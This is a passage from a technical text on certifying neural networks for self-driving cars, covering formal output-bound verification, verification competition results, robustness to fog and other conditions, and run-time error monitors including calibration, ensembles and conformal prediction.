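The argument that neural networks cannot pass certification rests partly on the premise that nobody can predict their output on unfamiliar, disturbed inputs, but nobody can predict how people will respond to such inputs either. An examiner cannot work out what a driver will do on every street, or inspect how the driver's mind defines a pedestrian. In some ways a network is easier to study, because a tester can run it on a million images, replay any failure exactly and expect every copy to behave alike.

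Licensing authorities nevertheless accept drivers after a short test, because the test is only a small part of what they know about them. People have similar eyesight, a lifetime of seeing other people and a fear of crashing, so a learner who stops for a pedestrian in a raincoat will very probably recognise one in a carnival costume. That inference is much weaker for a network, whose errors need not resemble human ones. Crash records for millions of drivers also give an average error rate, and courts can punish drivers or take away their licences. Unlike a single driver's blind spot, a network's is repeated in every car that runs it.

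*Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) defines a vehicle's predictability as how well the people around it can anticipate its next moves before they must commit to their own. A car with a very low error rate could still do badly by this measure if it often braked for no visible reason. Shinde and colleagues require the car to move in ways that people can interpret, but not to imitate human drivers.

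They also point out that ISO 26262 already relies on human behaviour. Its risk ratings include controllability, the chance that a driver reacts in time to prevent the harm, which assumes the driver is attentive. The standard therefore accepts an estimate of how people will usually react and doesn't require a forecast for each person.

A strict reading of the premise would therefore disqualify human drivers too, and certification cannot demand that much. A weaker version still holds, namely that for many networks nobody can yet predict the error rate and the car's behaviour well enough for driving without supervision. Human drivers also have the advantage that their record remains evidence about the same person. An update can replace a network overnight, and the old record then counts only as far as new tests show that the behaviour has carried over.

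## Proving bounds on a network's output

Because a network is a fixed calculation with known weights, its developer can do more than test it on sample inputs. Formal verification takes a mathematically described set of inputs and computes bounds on the output that hold for every input in the set, including images the network has never been run on. If those bounds lie inside the safe range, the output is safe for the whole set.

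### Local and global robustness

Most proofs about perception networks concern robustness to small changes. Let $N$ be the network and $x_0$ one particular image. The network is locally robust at $x_0$ if, for every image $x$,

$$\|x-x_0\|_\infty\le\delta\;\Longrightarrow\;\|N(x)-N(x_0)\|\le\varepsilon$$

The expression on the left is the largest change to any single pixel. So if no pixel changes by more than $\delta$, the output changes by at most $\varepsilon$. If the network outputs a label, the label must stay the same.

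Global robustness drops the fixed image. Wang and colleagues define it over an input region $D$:

$$\forall x_1,x_2\in D:\quad \|x_1-x_2\|\le\delta\;\Longrightarrow\;\|N(x_1)-N(x_2)\|\le\varepsilon$$

A proof of local robustness for a test photograph does not cover the next image the camera takes, so Wang and colleagues intend the local calculation to run during the drive. The car takes an image, bounds the estimation error around it, and checks whether it will stay safe over the next few steps. A guarantee before sale would require global robustness over every image the camera might record, which they describe as much harder to establish.

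It is also unclear what $D$ should be. Nobody has a formula for the set of road images, and the set of all possible pixel values is too large. When Cheng and colleagues started from that set, verification always produced counterexamples, such as images without texture, that experts rejected as unlike anything a camera would record.

Labels cause another difficulty for global robustness. If $D$ contains a picture with a pedestrian, a picture without one and all the blends between them, the correct label must change somewhere among the blends, so two nearly identical images will have different labels. Global robustness makes more sense for a continuous output, such as a distance or a confidence score.

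### Two neurons by hand

Output range analysis computes the limits on the output. Consider a network with one input $x$, which can be anything from −2 to 2, and two neurons that replace negative values with zero, a function called ReLU:

$$h_1=\max(0,x),\qquad h_2=\max(0,x-1),\qquad y=h_1-h_2$$

Suppose that $y$ is a steering command and that the car is safe if $y$ never exceeds 1.2.

The quickest method tracks an interval for each neuron. As $x$ runs from −2 to 2, $h_1$ lies between 0 and 2. The value $x-1$ runs from −3 to 1, so $h_2$ lies between 0 and 1. The resulting lower bound on $y$ is $0-1=-1$ and the upper bound is $2-0=2$, so this method cannot prove that the car is safe.

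These limits are too loose because the method doesn't account for both neurons having the same input. For $y$ to reach 2, $h_1$ would have to be 2 while $h_2$ is 0. But $h_1$ is 2 only when $x=2$, and then $h_2$ is 1. In a deep network, each layer's limits are loosened further in this way, on top of the looseness from the layer before.

A linear relaxation keeps some of the connection. If a neuron's value before the ReLU is $z$, and $z$ lies between a negative number $l$ and a positive number $u$, its output $h$ satisfies

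$$h\ge 0,\qquad h\ge z,\qquad h\le\frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}$$

These three lines form a triangle around the bent ReLU curve. Here they give $h_1\le(x+2)/2$ and $h_2\le(x+2)/4$. Because both limits depend on the same $x$, a linear program can find the largest and smallest $y$ consistent with all the limits. The largest is 1.5, at $x=1$, and the smallest is −0.5, at $x=0$. The upper bound is now tighter, but still above 1.2.

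Mixed-integer programming removes the remaining slack by adding a switch $a$ for each neuron, which must be 0 (off) or 1 (on):

$$h\ge 0,\qquad h\ge z,\qquad h\le u\,a,\qquad h\le z-l\,(1-a)$$

These conditions force $h=0$ when $a=0$ and $h=z$ when $a=1$, so they describe the ReLU exactly. In the example, the second neuron can be on only when the first is also on. When $x$ is below 0, both are off and $y=0$. Between 0 and 1, only the first is on and $y=x$. Above 1, both are on and $y=x-(x-1)=1$.

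| Method | Limits on $y$ | Proves $y\le1.2$? |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −1 to 2 | No |
| Linear relaxation | −0.5 to 1.5 | No |
| Mixed-integer program | 0 to 1 | Yes |

Wang and colleagues combine the three methods to save time. They compute an interval for every neuron, add the linear limits, and then tighten the ranges of the important neurons layer by layer with linear or mixed-integer programs. Each program goes back only a few layers, so it is much faster than a program for the whole network but gives somewhat looser limits.

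### The handwritten-digit study

Wang and colleagues tested this on the earlier network that sorts handwritten digits into odd and even. It has two convolution layers, which scan the 28-by-28 image for local patterns, followed by two ordinary layers. They built three versions that differ only in the function after the last layer. For 100 test images, they computed how far the output could move if each pixel changed by up to 0.01. This output is the continuous value before the odd-or-even classification, and it stands in for a quantity such as a car's position.

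| Final function | Range of the output | Average error bounds | Largest error bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.09 to 1.19 | −0.10 to 0.11 | −0.25 to 0.29 |
| ReLU | −2.12 to 1.23 | −0.19 to 0.19 | −0.47 to 0.51 |
| Sigmoid (an S-shaped curve) | −15.9 to 14.7 | −2.23 to 1.80 | −4.88 to 2.90 |

The sigmoid version has the largest numbers mainly because its output has the largest scale. The gap between the average bounds covers 16% of the output range in the first version, 11% in the second and 13% in the third.

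These are wide margins for a change of 0.01 per pixel. Wang and colleagues think the network's real output probably moves less than the largest bounds allow. They could not prove their motor safe with errors of 0.1. The motor's permitted range was about as wide as the first network's output range, so even that network's average bound would have been too loose to prove the motor safe. The method's inefficiency was also one reason they kept the two studies separate.

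### Why exact answers take so long

If the intervals leave 50 neurons undecided between on and off, there are $2^{50}$ combinations, about a million billion. Good programs rule out most of these without checking each one, but there is reason to doubt that any program can always do so quickly.

The reason is that a ReLU network can encode a logic puzzle. In the puzzle called 3-SAT, every condition has the form "$a$ or $b$ or not $c$", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies all the conditions together. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU checks one condition:

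$$1-\max\big(0,\;1-a-b-(1-c)\big)$$

This equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 when it fails. Additional neurons can check that every input is 0 or 1. Adding up the results gives a network whose output reaches a certain value only if the puzzle has a solution. A program that could quickly find the exact output limits of every ReLU network could therefore quickly solve every such puzzle, and nobody knows a way to do that. Problems at least as hard as these puzzles are called NP-hard.

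NP-hardness describes the worst case, so a particular network may still be easy to verify. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results on 100 networks built from such puzzles, with up to 100 variables each. Four programs solved all of them, with an average limit of 100 seconds per puzzle.

### What current programs can prove

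The competition takes place every year and is the best public record of what verification programs can do. Eight teams took part in 2025, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, and eleven in July 2026. The organisers run every program on rented machines of equal cost. Each task consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A program can prove the property, find an input that violates it, or give up. The winner in 2026 was α,β-CROWN, which uses linear limits and splits undecided neurons into cases. Some of its results were:

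| Network | Input | Average time limit | Proved | Violated | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance, 13,000 weights | 5 numbers | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Photo classifiers (100 classes), 2.5–3.8 million weights | 32×32 pixels | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Simplified YOLO object detector | 52×52 pixels | 300 s | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Traffic sign recognition, 0.9–1.8 million weights | 30×30 to 64×64 pixels | 480 s | 0 | 36 | 9 |
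| VGG-16 photo classifier, 138 million weights | 224×224 pixels | 1,200 s | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of weights is a poor guide to difficulty. VGG-16 is by far the largest network here, but in some of its tasks only one pixel changes. A small enough change leaves most neurons clearly on or off, so there are few cases to split. The proportions also depend on how researchers chose the tasks. For the photo classifiers, they removed images that a simple method could already verify.

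The object detector is the closest of these to a car's perception. The property to be proved is that at least one box still matches the same object, with enough confidence, after a small change to the image. A detector could satisfy this and still report a second pedestrian who isn't there, and the car would brake.

Cheng and colleagues describe driving networks that process images with millions of pixels and can have millions of neurons. A one-million-pixel image has about 370 times as many pixels as the small detector's images. Each result also covers only one image and others close to it. A camera that takes 30 images a second records 108,000 in an hour. If each image took five minutes, the time limit for the small detector, checking one hour of driving could take more than a year on one machine.

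To make the Audi network manageable, Cheng and colleagues verified only its last layers. They ran the training images, which came from one stretch of the A9 motorway in Germany, through the network and recorded the range of values each neuron in a late layer took. These ranges alone were often too loose, so they sometimes also recorded the differences between neighbouring neurons. They then proved their steering property for all values within the recorded limits. The proof holds only while the values stay within those limits, so the car needs a monitor to check that they do.

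The verification programs also contain errors. Ladner and colleagues report that eight of the thirteen programs had at least one incorrect answer or missing counterexample in the main track, including the winner, which had one. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none. Its developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

A false proof can be hard to catch. On a set of small image networks, the program ACT reported all 200 properties as proved, while the next best program reported 123. The researchers who proposed that test had removed most cases with a known violation, so it is unlikely to expose a program that wrongly reports properties as proved. A proof also may not hold on a car's computer, which rounds at every step, because many programs assume exact arithmetic. Ladner and colleagues list requiring programs to output a proof as a longer-term goal.

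### Fog is a large change to every pixel

A bound on the change per pixel is suitable for modelling an attacker who wants to alter an image invisibly, but not for modelling weather. For fog with a density of 0.02 per metre and a brightness of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, the fog formula used in corruption benchmarks gives a dark coat with a brightness of 0.1 an apparent brightness of 0.54 from 50 m away. This change of 0.44 is 44 times the limit in the digit study.

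Raising the limit to 0.44 doesn't help. If all the pixels of a photograph lie between 0.06 and 0.94, this limit also allows them all to become 0.5, which gives a plain grey rectangle. No network should find a pedestrian in that, so the property is false for any sensible detector. A limit on pixel changes suits an unfamiliar vehicle even less well, because the vehicle is a different object and not a slightly altered picture of a known one.

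Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, replace the thousands of separate pixel changes with a single number. In the CARLA driving simulator, they rendered each point on a road twice from the same camera position, once in clear conditions and once in fog, at night or with a low sun. They then considered every blend of the two images:

$$x(s)=x_{\text{clear}}+s\,(x_{\text{condition}}-x_{\text{clear}}),\qquad 0\le s\le 1$$

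For each point, the verifier bounds the steering command over all values of $s$ at once. Ghalan and colleagues applied this to four small steering networks, with 5,152 to 101,888 ReLU neurons, on two simulated roads at 20 miles per hour. A centred car could drift 0.67 m before leaving its lane, and they converted this distance into a maximum tolerable steering error of 0.84 degrees.

Without the need for test drives, the calculation identified conditions that made a network trained only on clear images fail. It also showed that checking only the rendered conditions is not enough, because one network passed in those conditions but had its worst case at an intermediate strength.

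The guarantee covers the steering command for the blended images. To extend it to lane-keeping, Ghalan and colleagues had to assume how long a steering error lasts. They fitted this duration, about 1.9 seconds by their formula, to simulated drives on one of the roads, so the extension is an estimate rather than a proof.

A blend also differs from thinner fog because it reduces the fog's effect by the same share everywhere. Halving the density of real fog reduces its effect by almost half on nearby objects but by much less on distant ones. Ghalan and colleagues tried the fog formula, and its images resembled the simulator's fog fairly well, but they abandoned the formula because the network reacted far more strongly to those images.

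Other researchers verify networks against changes in the camera's position. In one set of the competition's tasks, which uses indoor scenes, entrants determine whether a network still recognises an object after the camera moves or turns. The winner proved 93 of the 100 properties and found violations of six. However, the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre, and a running engine shakes a car's camera by more than that.

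A generative network can produce larger changes. In another set of tasks, one network generates an image of a vehicle at a requested distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the image. The property to be proved is that the estimate stays close to the requested distance. The best programs proved this in 8 of 21 cases and found violations in 12. Such a proof covers only images that the first network can generate, and these may leave out much of what a real camera would record.

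### Reachable sets computed from images

The set calculation for lane keeping took the perception error as given. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, instead compute a system's reachable set from the images. Their three simulated control tasks were a pendulum, a cart that balances a pole, and a two-link arm. In each, a six-layer network receives an image and outputs the control command.

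One method divides the picture into its moving parts, such as the cart and the pole, and describes how each part shifts or rotates as the state changes. If an arm's angle is between 40 and 45 degrees, this description gives an upper and a lower limit for every pixel. Passing those limits through the network gives all possible commands, and the equations of motion then give all possible next states. Each repetition extends the set of reachable states by one step.

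With colour images of 100 by 100 pixels, the method gave useful reachable sets for several steps in all three tasks. Estornell and colleagues write that earlier methods could not produce such a set for even one step with the cart or the arm. Computing the pixel limits took 4 seconds for the pendulum, 17 for the cart and 26 for the arm. The sets grew looser with every step, most of all for the arm's second link, and were generally looser for larger images.

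This method is much harder to apply to a street. It needs equations for how the system moves and a scene that someone has already divided into known parts. The list of parts is short for a pendulum on a plain background, but for a road it would have to include every object that might appear, and the proof would not cover any object left out.

Some researchers therefore settle for limits on the perception error that hold with a chosen probability, like those from recorded runs described earlier. In *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025) argue that a worst-case limit may be impossible without unrealistic assumptions. They take the largest error from each recorded drive and sort these errors from smallest to largest. With 99 recorded drives, the error in a new drive of the same kind stays below the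 95th value with a probability of at least 95%.

Setting a separate limit for each region of the state space requires more data. To keep 95% overall with five regions, each region needs 99%, so its limit must be the largest of the 99 recorded errors. With six regions, 99 drives would not give a finite limit.

### The case for partial guarantees

Verification researchers do not generally claim to have proved a whole car safe. Ghalan and colleagues present their method as a complement to simulation, because the proof covers all the strengths of fog between the few that simulation samples. They illustrate the benefit with 133 points on one road, where ten strengths at each point would make $10^{133}$ combinations. This overstates the saving, because their method bounds the steering at each point separately. Simulation could therefore sample the same thing with 1,330 images, though it would still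 leave gaps between the ten strengths.

Proofs are also much more complete for networks that receive a few numbers instead of an image. The aircraft network has five inputs, and three programs settled all 186 of its properties. Another set of tasks required a property to hold over the whole range of states of a simulated control system, with each state described by two to six numbers. Three programs settled all twelve cases, proving the property in six and finding violations in the other six. A developer could therefore hope to verify a small network that chooses the car's speed from distances and velocities. The camera network that supplies those distances would still need other evidence.

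Developers can also train networks to be easier to verify. One method computes interval bounds during training and penalises the network when the worst case within them is wrong, which favours weights that keep the bounds narrow. Ladner and colleagues list results for six image classifiers trained in a related way. In the setting that allowed pixel changes of up to 2/255, one network that sorts small photographs into ten classes was right on 83.5% of unaltered test images. The verifier proved that the network classified 66.0% of the images correctly under every allowed change. In the setting that allowed changes of up to 8/255, these figures fell to 57.2% and 35.5%.

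A wider version of the first network was right on more images, 85.4%, but the verifier proved it robust on a smaller share, 60.3%. The wider network may not be less robust, because the verifier ran out of time on 14.3% of its images, even with 1,000 seconds for each, compared with 6.6% for the narrower network. If all the unfinished cases turned out to be robust, the wider network would have a slightly higher share of robust images.

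A proof rate of 66% for changes that people can barely see is far too low to support a claim about emergency braking. The violations are useful sooner than the proofs. They also require less trust in the software, because the program supplies the input for each violation it reports, and an engineer can run the network on that input to see the wrong answer. For the traffic sign networks, the winning program found such images in 36 of 45 cases and proved none of the rest, which is reason enough to retrain those networks.

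## Estimating at run time whether the network is wrong

A proof about one image and others very similar to it covers almost nothing of what a car's camera will record. Engineers therefore also use run-time monitors, components that estimate during the drive whether another component's latest output is correct. If a monitor flags the network's "empty road" output as possibly wrong early enough, the car can slow down or alert the driver.

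A monitor can examine the sensor data, the network's internal values, its final output or a combination of these, according to *Introspection of DNN-based Perception Functions in Automated Driving Systems* by Yatbaz, Dianati and Woodman. The output is the easiest place to start, because most networks already produce a number that looks like a probability.

### Confidence scores and calibration

A network that chooses between labels first computes a raw score $z_k$ for each label $k$. The softmax function turns these scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

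$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The constant $T$, called the temperature, is normally 1. If the raw scores are then 4 for "pedestrian", 1 for "bollard" and 0 for "empty road", "pedestrian" gets 0.94. Engineers call the largest of the resulting values the network's confidence.

Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and how often the network is right. Of 100 outputs with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be correct. The usual measure is the expected calibration error. It sorts $n$ outputs into bins $B_1,\dots,B_M$ by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its size:

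$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Suppose a detector reports 1,000 boxes, which fall into three bins:

| Confidence | Boxes | Average confidence | Share correct | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/3 | 200 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | 300 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.03 |
| 2/3 to 1 | 500 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05 |

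The detector's expected calibration error is 0.09. A monitor needs scores that differ between right and wrong outputs, and a low calibration error does not guarantee this. This detector gets 57% of its boxes right, so if it gave every box a confidence of 0.57, the error would be zero but the scores could not be used to tell right boxes from wrong ones.

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) found that newer networks were overconfident. An old five-layer network had an average confidence close to its accuracy. A 110-layer network was more accurate, but its average confidence exceeded its accuracy. One reason is that even after a network labels almost all its training images correctly, it can keep lowering its loss by becoming more confident.

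Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides all the raw scores by one constant $T$, which engineers choose using labelled images not used in training. In the example, $T=2$ lowers the confidence in "pedestrian" from 0.94 to 0.74. The ranking of the labels doesn't change, so the network makes as many mistakes as before.

A further problem is that detectors score only the objects they report. If a detector misses the person behind the mirror, it gives no confidence score for that person. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) points out that a detector also gives no probability that a region is empty, so there is nothing to recalibrate where it reports no object.

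### What bad weather does to calibration

Temperature scaling relies on the labelled images resembling those the car will meet. In *Query2Uncertainty*, Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) tested how well calibration holds when the two differ. They fitted score adjustments for a camera detector and a lidar detector on clean nuScenes data, separately for each object class, then measured the calibration error on clean data and on data with ten kinds of simulated damage. Besides temperature scaling, they tried isotonic regression, which maps the detector's confidence to the observed share of correct boxes using a step function that never decreases.

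| Detector | Adjustment | Error on clean data | Error on damaged data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | None | 8.6% | 13.0% |
| Camera | Temperature scaling | 5.3% | 10.3% |
| Camera | Isotonic regression | 3.0% | 7.4% |
| Lidar | None | 15.5% | 22.5% |
| Lidar | Temperature scaling | 7.8% | 13.4% |
| Lidar | Isotonic regression | 1.9% | 7.1% |

The adjustments still helped on damaged data, but the best lidar result became almost four times worse. A developer who had checked calibration only in clear conditions would have expected an error of 2%.

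The average can also hide the errors that matter most. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) fitted temperatures on one collection of chest X-rays and applied them to another. The calibration error rose in some cases and fell in others, but the networks' confidence in their wrong answers rose systematically.

Even a successful recalibration does not restore the detector's performance. In a test on simulated fog described in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, recalibration improved the scores, but the fog still made the boxes less accurate.

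### Dropout sampling and deep ensembles

A single network's confidence can be high even for an image unlike anything in its training data, so engineers also compare several predictions for the same image.

Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random share of a network's units at each step, so that the network doesn't depend on a few of them. Engineers normally turn dropout off after training. In dropout sampling, they leave it on and run the same image through the network many times, with different units switched off each time. A deep ensemble consists of several separately trained networks, like those in the earlier examples of disagreement between models.

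Engineers can measure disagreement among the answers with mutual information if the answers are labels, or with variance if they are steering angles. Answers of 1, 2 and 3 degrees have the same average as −10, 2 and 14 degrees, but the second set varies much more, which is a reason to slow down.

Both methods are harder to use with object detectors. Each run gives a different list of boxes, and software has to work out which boxes belong to the same object. Beemelmanns and colleagues found that this step often merged neighbouring traffic cones and barriers. The camera detector's calibration error was 9.5% with six runs and 9.1% with six networks, both slightly worse than for the single unadjusted network, and accuracy also fell.

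### Unfamiliar input and internal activations

Some monitors check whether the image resembles the training data, without using the network's output. SelfOracle, a monitor for driving systems, does this with an autoencoder, a network trained to compress an image into a few numbers and rebuild it. The autoencoder rebuilds unfamiliar images less accurately than familiar ones, so SelfOracle raises an alarm when the reconstruction error is large.

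Other monitors look at activations, the values that the network's units produce for the current image. A simple example is the range check that Cheng, Huang and colleagues needed for their proof about the Audi network. In a more refined version, Beemelmanns and colleagues record the detector's internal description of each correctly detected training object and fit a probability density to these descriptions. If a new object's description falls where the density is low, their method lowers the detector's confidence. On damaged data, the method improved every classification result they list, but often only slightly, as when the lidar detector's 7.1% became 6.9%.

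The network is not necessarily wrong when its input is unfamiliar. A new billboard may be unlike anything in the training set without affecting pedestrian detection. The network can also be wrong when its input seems familiar, as with the mirror in the dusk scene, which looks like ordinary road.

### Predicting crashes in a simulator

Researchers test whether such signals warn of failures by letting networks drive in simulators until they fail. In *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*, Michelmore, Kwiatkowska and Gal (2018) tested a network this way as it steered a simulated car at about 15 miles per hour from camera images. They divided the steering angles into 200 classes, ran each image through the network 128 times with dropout on, and calculated the mutual information.

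In the five crashes listed, this measure peaked between 1.2 and 5.2 seconds before impact. With the threshold chosen for warning three seconds before a crash, it flagged 73% of the moments that led to a crash and 28% of those that did not. The simulator sent six images a second, so if the 28% rate applied to every image, the driver would get about 100 false alarms a minute.

Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024), in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, ran a much larger comparison in the same simulator. Their steering networks had learned to drive in sunshine at up to 30 miles per hour. The 265 failures came from drives in rain, snow, fog and darkness, and from deliberately faulty networks driving in sunshine. Each monitor's alarm threshold came from normal sunny drives. The results below average over warnings one, two and three seconds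 ahead:

| Monitor | Failures caught | Alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 94% | 96% |
| Ensemble of 5 networks | 94% | 78% |
| Dropout, 32 runs | 92% | 37% |
| SelfOracle | 79% | 60% |
| ThirdEye, which uses maps of the image areas that influence the network | 88% | 24% |

Ensembles did best, and the small ensemble needed only 2.5 milliseconds per image. Each network was only about 5 megabytes, so running five copies of a car's full perception system would take far more computation. Earlier warnings were less reliable, with the large ensemble catching every failure one second ahead but only 84% three seconds ahead.

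SelfOracle caught 95% of the failures in extreme weather but only 57% of those caused by faulty networks. The faulty networks were tested on a sunny road, where the images were familiar, and SelfOracle's autoencoder checks the images but not the steering network.

The ensembles' high precision is less certain than it looks, because Grewal and colleagues counted false alarms on only three sunny drives, one for each set of failures. That is too little driving to establish a low false-alarm rate.

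### From steering networks to complete driving systems

Since then, researchers have moved on to complete driving systems and trained monitors on crashes as well as normal driving. In *EvoEye*, Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026) connected Baidu's Apollo driving software, including its perception, to the CARLA simulator. They tested it on a highway where other cars cut in and at a junction without protected turns. Their monitor, FusionMonitor, uses ten time steps of detected objects, their predicted paths, the car's planned path and its control commands to estimate whether a collision will follow within three seconds.

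With thresholds meant to flag 1% of safe frames, SelfOracle flagged 8% of the unsafe frames on the highway and 24% at the junction. FusionMonitor did clearly better, flagging 18% and 54%, but both figures are well below those from the simpler simulator. Cheng, Briand and Xie then searched for scenarios in which their monitor was wrong and retrained it on them, which raised the figures to 22% on the highway and 56% at the junction.

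Uncertainty from dropout can rank situations by difficulty. *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (2026) sorted 113,000 simulated episodes by their uncertainty. In the least uncertain tenth, 1.0% ended in a collision, off the road or short of the goal, compared with 15.0% in the most uncertain tenth. A simple formula converted the uncertainty into failure probabilities with a calibration error of 0.014 on new maps. But an alarm that went off for every episode in the most uncertain tenth would be false 85% of the time.

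Estimating uncertainty at run time has so far improved the driving itself only modestly where researchers have measured the effect. In *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025), a simple rule based on the spread of sampled paths raised the simulated driving score by 1.7%.

False alarms matter less when failure prediction is used in testing, where they waste only some computing time. In *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Naziri and Stocco (2025) forecast near misses in simulated drives, then varied the scenario around each one, and found 38% more failures than with an earlier failure predictor.

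### Rare errors and false alarms

Most outputs of a good network are right, and this makes a monitor's alarms hard to trust. Suppose the network is wrong in 1 frame out of 10,000, and a monitor catches 99% of the errors but also flags 1% of the good frames. A million frames contain 100 errors, of which the monitor catches 99. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 good frames. The share of alarms that are right is

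$$\frac{99}{99+9{,}999}\approx 1\%$$

At 30 frames a second, the car would get about 18 false alarms a minute. Catching the one error the monitor still misses would barely change this. The monitor would have to flag at most about 1 in 10,000 good frames for half of its alarms to be right.

Published results usually look better than they would on ordinary roads because failures are common in the tests. In *EvoEye*, more than half of the junction scenarios ended in a collision, and 8.7% of the frames were unsafe. With the stricter threshold, 79% of FusionMonitor's alarms in those tests were correct. If the monitor kept the same detection and false-alarm rates on a road where 1 frame in 10,000 was unsafe, about 0.4% of its alarms would be correct.

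An alarm may not be useful even when failures are frequent. *Centaur* (Sima, Chitta and colleagues, 2025) tested uncertainty measures on a planner that failed outright in 15.6% of frames. The best measure caught 62.8% of the failures and was right about 73.6% of all frames. Accuracy is a poor measure here, because a monitor that never raised an alarm would have been right about 84.4% of frames while catching no failures. But the published rates also imply that only about a third of the alarms were correct, and the false alarms were a problem in practice. When each alarm replaced the planned path with a cautious one, the car hardly made any progress.

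Designers can suppress brief false alarms by requiring several alarms in a row before the system reacts. If false alarms were independent, requiring three in a row would reduce a 1% false-alarm rate per frame to one in a million. But they tend to cluster, since a patch of glare affects many frames, and the requirement also discards real warnings. In the highway test, with a looser threshold, SelfOracle warned of 97% of the collisions when one alarm was enough and 12% when it needed ten in a row. *AutoAgent0* (2026) describes a simulated car that hit a pedestrian because its uncertainty warning did not last for the required three updates.

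### Conformal prediction

The thresholds so far don't guarantee a limit on how often the network's error will exceed a given size. Conformal prediction, the method used earlier to derive error limits from recorded drives, does guarantee one. It turns an estimate, such as the distance to the car ahead, into an interval that contains the true value with probability at least $1-\alpha$, for a chosen $\alpha$.

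Engineers first collect a calibration set, $n$ labelled examples that they did not use in training. They compute a score for each, here the absolute error in metres, and sort the scores from smallest to largest. They then pick the score in position

$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. This score, $q$, is the half-width of the interval around every new estimate.

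With 99 calibration errors and $\alpha=0.1$, $k$ is 90. If the 90th smallest error is 1.5 m, an estimate of 30 m becomes an interval from 28.5 to 31.5 m. If nothing distinguishes the new, unknown error from the other 99, it is equally likely to take any place in a sorted list of all 100. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the interval contains the true value. This holds for any network and any error distribution.

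The guarantee assumes that the calibration errors and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 errors is equally likely. It is also an average over cases. Suppose 10% of the calibration images come from night drives. The interval could contain the true distance in 98% of daytime images and 18% of night images and still have 90% coverage overall, because $0.9\times0.98+0.1\times0.18=0.90$. If the car then did half its driving at night, coverage would fall to 58%. The errors by day and by night would be distributed as before, but the new mixture breaks exchangeability.

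The 90% is also an average over possible calibration sets. For a single set of 99 errors, the true coverage typically differs from 90% by about 3 percentage points. A larger set reduces this difference but does not solve the problem with the night drives.

In *Safe Adaptive Cruise Control Under Perception Uncertainty*, Li, Girard and Kolmanovsky (2025) built the method into a cruise control that keeps its distance from the car ahead. An ensemble of three different networks uses two camera images to estimate the distance $\mu$ to that car and a rough uncertainty $\sigma$. The score is the error divided by $\sigma$, so the interval $\mu\pm q\sigma$ widens as $\sigma$ grows. They trained the networks on 29,580 simulated images and used 10,000 more for calibration.

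The controller also needs the difference in speed, which it gets by comparing two successive distances. Each distance falls outside its interval with probability $\alpha$, so both are inside with probability at least $1-2\alpha$. If the car ahead keeps its speed, the same bound holds for the predicted positions over the next three seconds. The controller then chooses an acceleration that keeps a safe gap for every distance in the interval. In the simulated test, the car started too close, braked hard and then followed at a safe distance.

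A bound of 98% would be weak for a product, because an hour contains 1,200 three-second stretches and the bound would allow an average of 24 violations of the safe gap in that time. The final version of the controller also makes the interval for each image as wide as the available room permits and calculates the safety probability from that width, but the coverage theorem applies to a probability fixed beforehand. If the ensemble is wrong but its estimated uncertainty $\sigma$ is small, the calculated probability will still be high.

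Li and colleagues collected the training images at clear noon with a single model of car ahead. The intervals widened in simulated heavy rain and at night, as they should. But the theorem does not guarantee that they are wide enough, because images from those conditions are not exchangeable with the calibration set.

Adaptive variants correct the interval as errors come in. In a version that Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed in 2021, the software updates $\alpha$ after each prediction:

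$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma\,(\alpha-\text{err}_t)$$

Here $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the true value fell outside the interval (a miss) and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ sets the speed of the correction. With a target of $\alpha=0.05$ and $\gamma=0.01$, a miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.0095, which widens the next interval. Each success raises $\alpha_t$ by 0.0005, so 19 successes offset one miss. After 10,000 predictions, the share of misses is within one percentage point of 5%, regardless of how the weather has changed.

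This removes the need for exchangeability but gives a weaker guarantee. It controls only the long-run share of misses, so they could all come in the first minute of fog. To maintain the guarantee, the method may also make an interval infinitely wide, which a cruise control cannot use. The software also needs the true value after each prediction. That value is easy to get when the software forecasts where another car will be one second later, but a camera-only car never measures the true distance.

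### Checking the monitor

Many monitors, including SelfOracle's autoencoder and FusionMonitor, are neural networks themselves. A sceptic can therefore ask why anyone should trust the monitor when the network it checks needs supervision, and whether the monitor needs its own monitor.

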